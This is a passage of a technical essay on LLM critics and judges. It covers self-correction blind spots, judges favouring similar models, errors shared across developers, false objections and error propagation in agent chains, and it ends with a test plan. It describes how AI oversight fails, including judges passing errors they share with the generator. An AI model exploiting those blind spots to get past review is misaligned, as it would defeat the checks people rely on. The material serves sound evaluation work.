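In the opening example, the critic accepts 855 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 97.7% of accepted answers are right and the gain is 7.7 points. With the shared errors, it accepts 60 wrong ones, and the gain drops to 3.4 points. The measure estimates the improvement from having the generator retry until the critic accepts an answer. It doesn't cover revision, where the generator can also make a right answer wrong.

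### Errors a model can fix only in someone else's text

Some self-checks fail even though the model can recognize the mistake. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in a model's own answer or in the user's message, and measured how often the model still reached the right result:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in its own answer / success rate with the error in the user's message)

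A model that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that these models could often correct themselves but rarely started to. Tsui attributes this to training examples, which seldom show a writer noticing a mistake and fixing it. A developer who uses one model to both write and review answers should therefore present the draft as text to review, not as the model's own earlier answer.

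Presenting errors as someone else's helps much less when the errors are natural. When Tsui did this with mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models often know enough to fix a planted error, but a natural error may come from something they learned wrongly. A test with only planted errors can therefore make a critic look far better than it will be in use.

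### Preference for familiar answers

Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that language models acting as judges favor their own text. This bias is hard to measure because a judge that gives its own answers high scores might simply write better answers, so a fair test needs a separate measure of quality.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used 8,707 questions that work both as multiple choice and as free text. They scored 39 models on the multiple-choice version against an answer key, then had nine judges mark the free-text answers right or wrong without the key. Qwen2.5-72B rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B above Llama-3.1-70B, marking 71% of its answers right compared with 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher against the key, with 51% compared with 41%.

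The preference also extended to unrelated models that made similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues measured the similarity of two models with a statistic like Cohen's kappa, subtracting the agreement that the models' accuracy alone would produce. A model's similarity to the judge had an average correlation of 0.84 with the judge's scores. After controlling for accuracy, they still found a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. These correlations don't show that similarity causes the higher scores, but it could, because a judge that has learned the wrong capital of a country will mark that capital as right, whichever model wrote it.

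The same mechanism produces false objections. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) scored models against a judge model's own answers instead of the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A weak critic paired with a strong generator will therefore tend to challenge correct answers to questions the critic would have got wrong.

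### How much a critic from another developer helps

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on questions with three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. For 349 models on a harder set of questions, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two models that both gave the correct answer would then be counted as wrong.

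Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, but only by about two percentage points in the first set and about seven in the second. More accurate models agreed more, even across companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, so the two strongest models from different developers may not be very independent of each other.

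Tests from 2026 mostly confirm this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to the support test in fact-checking. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The formula for the number of independent votes, with k judges and average correlation φ, is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

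For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. Having the models reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. The average correlation was 0.39 between models from different families and about 0.44 between models from the same family, but the second figure comes from only two pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.60.

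This test used the majority vote of 100 people as the right answer. They often disagreed with each other, so some of the errors are debatable. The correlation was 0.44 on a separate task that compared two responses and had clearer right answers.

Other kinds of judgment show similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The usual range for people is only 0.1 to 0.3, even though unlikely events surprise them too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model from another company, even at high reasoning effort. Vague grading rules and disagreement among the human raters may explain some of those shared errors.

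Using a critic from a second developer can still help. Lu and colleagues tested critics on nine sets of problems and found the largest gains when the generator and critic came from different model families, and the smallest when a model checked itself. The critic accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more like the generator's. Gains were larger in math and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. A critic without a search tool is therefore a poor choice for checking names and dates.

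The most concrete figures come from an experiment with planted errors in financial reports. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, gave several models 346 wrong figures to find without access to the right ones. Their counts show how much a second critic would add:

| Critics | Errors missed by the better one | Missed by both | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
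| Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84 | 45 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5 | 45 | 25 | 11 |

In both pairs, adding the second critic cut the misses by almost half, but about twice as many errors remained as would be expected if the two critics' misses were independent. The counts cover only wrong figures, so they leave out any correct figures that a second critic would challenge.

Whether two models come from different developers is a weak guide to how well they will work as a pair. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, pairing probes from different model families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Even independent probes would both accept some false claims, and the share varied from 0.5% to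 29% across pairs. Testing three or four candidate critics on the same drafts is likely to be more useful than following a rule about developers. Giving the critic current evidence may help even more, because it can expose an error that every model has learned.

### Objections to correct answers

A critic can invent a problem as well as miss one. In 2024, OpenAI found that critics it had built for code caught more bugs than people did but also reported some that didn't exist. A programmer can check a reported bug by running the code, but a generator has no such test when a critic wrongly objects to a sentence about history.

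Some false objections come from a badly worded instruction. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) studied three agents planning a trip. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city, and the other two agents had the right one. A judge flagged every statement that contradicted the facts. When the agents could read one another's messages, the judge's flags rose from 28.9% to 55.4% of the facts checked, and the error seemed to be spreading.

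A planner might correctly write, "The booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona," even though Lisbon is the wrong city. In October 2026, Rodrigues had three models from different companies distinguish wrong values that an agent stated as its own from values it attributed to someone else.

| Share of facts | Agents working separately | Agents reading all messages |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge's flags | 28.9% | 55.4% |
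| Wrong value stated as the agent's own | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Wrong value attributed to another source | 14.8% | 36.9% |

The increase came from agents reporting the conflict. Of 50 messages from the two agents with the right city, none stated the wrong city as fact, and 49 attributed it to another source. Rodrigues withdrew the claim, published in June, that sharing messages had spread the error.

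No person has yet checked the new labels, and the result depends somewhat on the judges. In later trials, sharing messages lowered the rate of stated errors by 5.1 percentage points when two Claude judges had to agree, and raised it by 1.6 points when either was enough. Both changes are much smaller than the original increase of 26.5 points. A critic with the old instruction would discourage the sentences that make a disagreement visible. The critic should be prompted to flag a draft for asserting a false claim, not for merely containing one.

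### When the generator gives way

A false objection causes harm when the generator accepts it. Suppose an assistant correctly says that changing a ticket costs $75, and a critic using last year's file objects that the fee is $50. The objection quotes a document and sounds authoritative, so the generator changes the answer. The user gets a wrong fee that the system has supposedly checked.

GPT-3.5's steep drop on common-sense questions in the 2023 test shows how easily this can happen. The wrong options were often related to the question, and a request to look for problems may have pushed the model toward another option. The prompt's wording made a big difference. After one review, Llama 2's math score fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain.

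In the opening example without shared errors, suppose the generator fixes 90% of the errors the critic catches and gives way on a third of the false objections. It repairs 72 answers and spoils 15, a clear improvement. With a better generator that gets only 10 of 1,000 answers wrong, the same critic would lead to about 7 repairs and 17 spoiled answers. The general condition for a critic to help is:

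e × r × c > (1 − e) × f × g

Here e is the generator's error rate, r is the critic's recall, c is the share of caught errors that the generator corrects, f is the critic's false positive rate, and g is the share of false objections that the generator accepts. With these figures, the critic does more harm than good when the generator's error rate is below about 2.3%. A team that upgrades its generator but keeps its old critic could therefore get worse answers than the new generator would produce alone.

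### Errors that pass down a chain of agents

In their main experiment, Singh and Pawar tracked planted errors through four agents. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes, a writer turned them into a report, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency. Each agent received only the previous agent's text. Singh and Pawar planted the errors right after the researcher's step by changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40%.

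GPT-4o, working without the filings, spotted 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's text and 50.9% in the final report. A wrong cost of $71.2 billion could become "an 8.3% increase" and then a sentence about "significant cost headwinds". To spot the error in the percentage, a checker has to work back to the two figures used to calculate it.

The team then tried a program that compared numbers with reference values. When it ran only on the final report, 58.4% of the errors remained, only slightly fewer than the 60.7% without any check. When it ran after each of the first three agents and passed corrections on, 16.2% remained.

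This comparison exaggerates the benefit of timing. The final check could detect errors but not correct them, since no agent came after it. The program also had reference values that a real product would usually lack. A fairer comparison would let the final check send the report back for revision.

Singh and Pawar model the chain by multiplying the chances that an error gets past each check:

chance of survival = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

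The actual figure was higher, at 16.2%. The model's assumption that each check has a fresh chance of catching an error looks doubtful, since the first check caught 261 of the 346 errors and the other two together caught only five more. The third check's detection rate was probably low partly because some errors had already disappeared from the text.

Still, the results support checking figures against their source before another agent calculates with them. If the budget covers only one such check, it should come right after the research step. A critic can then review the final report for omissions and unsupported conclusions, which appear only once the report is written. Corrections also need checking, because in about a third of the cases where the program caught an error, the next agent removed the wrong figure without adding the right one, leaving a gap in the report.

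Rodrigues' agents resisted the wrong city because each had the right one in its instructions, while Singh and Pawar's later agents had nothing to compare the figures with. When Rodrigues used Claude Opus 5.5 for the agents, sharing messages reduced wrong values stated as fact from 15.6% to 1.8%, as judged by Opus. The test had only 16 trials in each condition, but it suggests that later agents should receive the sources along with the previous agent's text.

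### A test plan for critics

The test needs both planted and natural errors. Planted errors are easy to make and come with a known answer, but they shouldn't be too obvious. In the financial test, Gemini caught 48 of 49 wrong percentages but only 188 of 270 wrong dollar amounts, because a large change to a percentage often looks absurd. Changing a fee from $75 to $80 is a better test than changing it to $7,500. Natural errors should come from the product's own generator, and people should check its answers against sources.

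Most drafts in the test should be correct, since most real drafts are. Some of these should be easy to challenge, such as drafts that state a surprising fact, give a fee that changed last week, or quote someone else's mistake.

When the critic misses a natural error, the tester can ask it the underlying question without showing the draft. If the critic gives the same wrong answer, it shares the error with the model that wrote the draft, and it needs better evidence or needs to be replaced. If it answers correctly, the draft probably influenced it, and hiding the draft, as Li and colleagues do, may help.

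The team should then run the whole loop and compare every final answer with its draft. With the shared errors from the opening example, and the same rates of correcting and giving way as before, the result would be:

| Draft | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| Right (900) | 885 | 15 |
| Wrong (100) | 36 | 64 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92.1%. Reporting only the 36 repairs would hide the 15 harmful revisions. The margin of error, which depends on the 51 answers that changed, is also wide. The true gain could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 3.5 points, so a test of 100 answers would be nearly useless for measuring it.

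An improvement of 2.1 points is worthwhile only if no other use of the same money would produce a larger one. Huang and colleagues used 1,319 math problems to compare a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote among separate answers from the same model.

| Responses per problem | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

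The debate looked like a success when compared with a single answer, which scored 76.7%, but not when compared with a vote over an equal number of responses. A test of a critic needs the same kind of control, in which the generator works without the critic but gets as much extra computation as the critic uses. The generator could use this to reason for longer, to take a vote among several answers, or, for long reports, to write several drafts and pick one. Matching the number of tokens is better than matching the number of calls. A third version of the test, in which the generator acts as its own critic, shows whether the second model adds anything.

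People should grade at least a sample of the final answers. If another model grades the rest, it should come from a developer that made neither the generator nor the critic, though it may still share errors with both. Kim and colleagues recommend checking a grading model against known answers separately for each model it grades.

After launch, a team can find some shared errors without labels by using pairs of opposite claims, the method in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. The team asks both models whether "A Saver ticket is refundable" is true, and separately whether "A Saver ticket is nonrefundable" is. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. In tests of models' written verdicts, with an adjustment for their tendency to say yes, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset.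 It can't expose the rest, in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.
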